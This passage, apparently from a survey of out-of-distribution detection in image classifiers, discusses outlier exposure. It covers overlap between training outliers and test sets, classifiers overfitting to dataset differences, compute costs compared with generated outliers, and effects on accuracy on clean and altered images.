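Specialised fields have fewer outlier datasets to choose from, although suitable data sometimes exists. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a system trained to recognise unfamiliar skin diseases using images of other diseases as outliers. Keeping those diseases as separate labelled classes worked much better than combining them into a single outlier class. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the fine distinctions that near OOD detection requires.

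Large outlier datasets also tend to overlap with the test outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier on nine groups of ImageNet animals and used the rest of ImageNet as outliers. The share of aircraft photographs missed fell from 50.2% to 0.2%, and the share of car photographs missed fell from 73.2% to 0.04%. Flowers improved much less, from 60.1% to 21.1%, probably because the rest of ImageNet contains airliners and many kinds of car but very few flowers, which makes the aircraft and car tests close to ordinary supervised classification.

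Generated outliers can also overlap with the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues paint unusual objects into driving photographs, and 20 of their 90 kinds of object also occur in the test sets. Training with a reduced list gave worse results overall, which they attribute to the loss of variety rather than the missing overlap. Generating outliers from a list has the advantage that anyone can inspect the list and remove the test categories.

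The classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset an image comes from. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that when the outliers come from a different dataset, a detector tends to overfit to differences between the two collections. In an extreme case, Bitterwolf and colleagues resized the outliers by a different method from the ID images. Training loss fell to nearly zero, but the classifier did not generalise to the test outliers. NCIS's experiments showed the same sensitivity in generated images, so switching to a generator does not avoid the problem. The SCOOD benchmark addresses this problem by mixing ID images into the unlabelled outlier collection, which forces the detector to rely on content.

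### Compute and accuracy

Real outliers take no time to generate, but training on them still takes compute. The procedure of Hendrycks and colleagues, which Bitterwolf and colleagues copied, uses two outliers per training image and so adds two forward and backward passes for each one. FIG's sampler adds between one and ten. The two methods can therefore take similar amounts of compute, at least when FIG's search stops early. ATOL took 57 seconds for each pass over the CIFAR training data, compared with 107 seconds for the joint confidence loss. None of these figures include the human work of collecting and filtering a real dataset.

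Using fewer outliers reduces the work of generating or collecting them. Ilyas and colleagues kept a quarter of their generated outliers and still got most of the improvement in detecting unfamiliar objects, with no measurable drop in performance on known ones.

Outlier exposure has little effect on accuracy for ordinary test images. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues, fine-tuning changed the error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Confidence also matched accuracy more closely, with the typical gap falling from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points on a test set that was half outliers, which count as errors. The energy loss can reduce accuracy more. In the OpenImages experiments, it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%, while the uniform target left it unchanged.

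Li and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on altered images of the known classes. On these images, their CIFAR-10 classifier lost more than 10% of accuracy after outlier exposure, compared with ordinary training. This matters for a system that has to work in poor conditions, and it would not show up in tests on clean images. Generated outliers might cause the same damage. The accuracy figures for FIG and GOOD come from ordinary test images, so they cannot rule this out.
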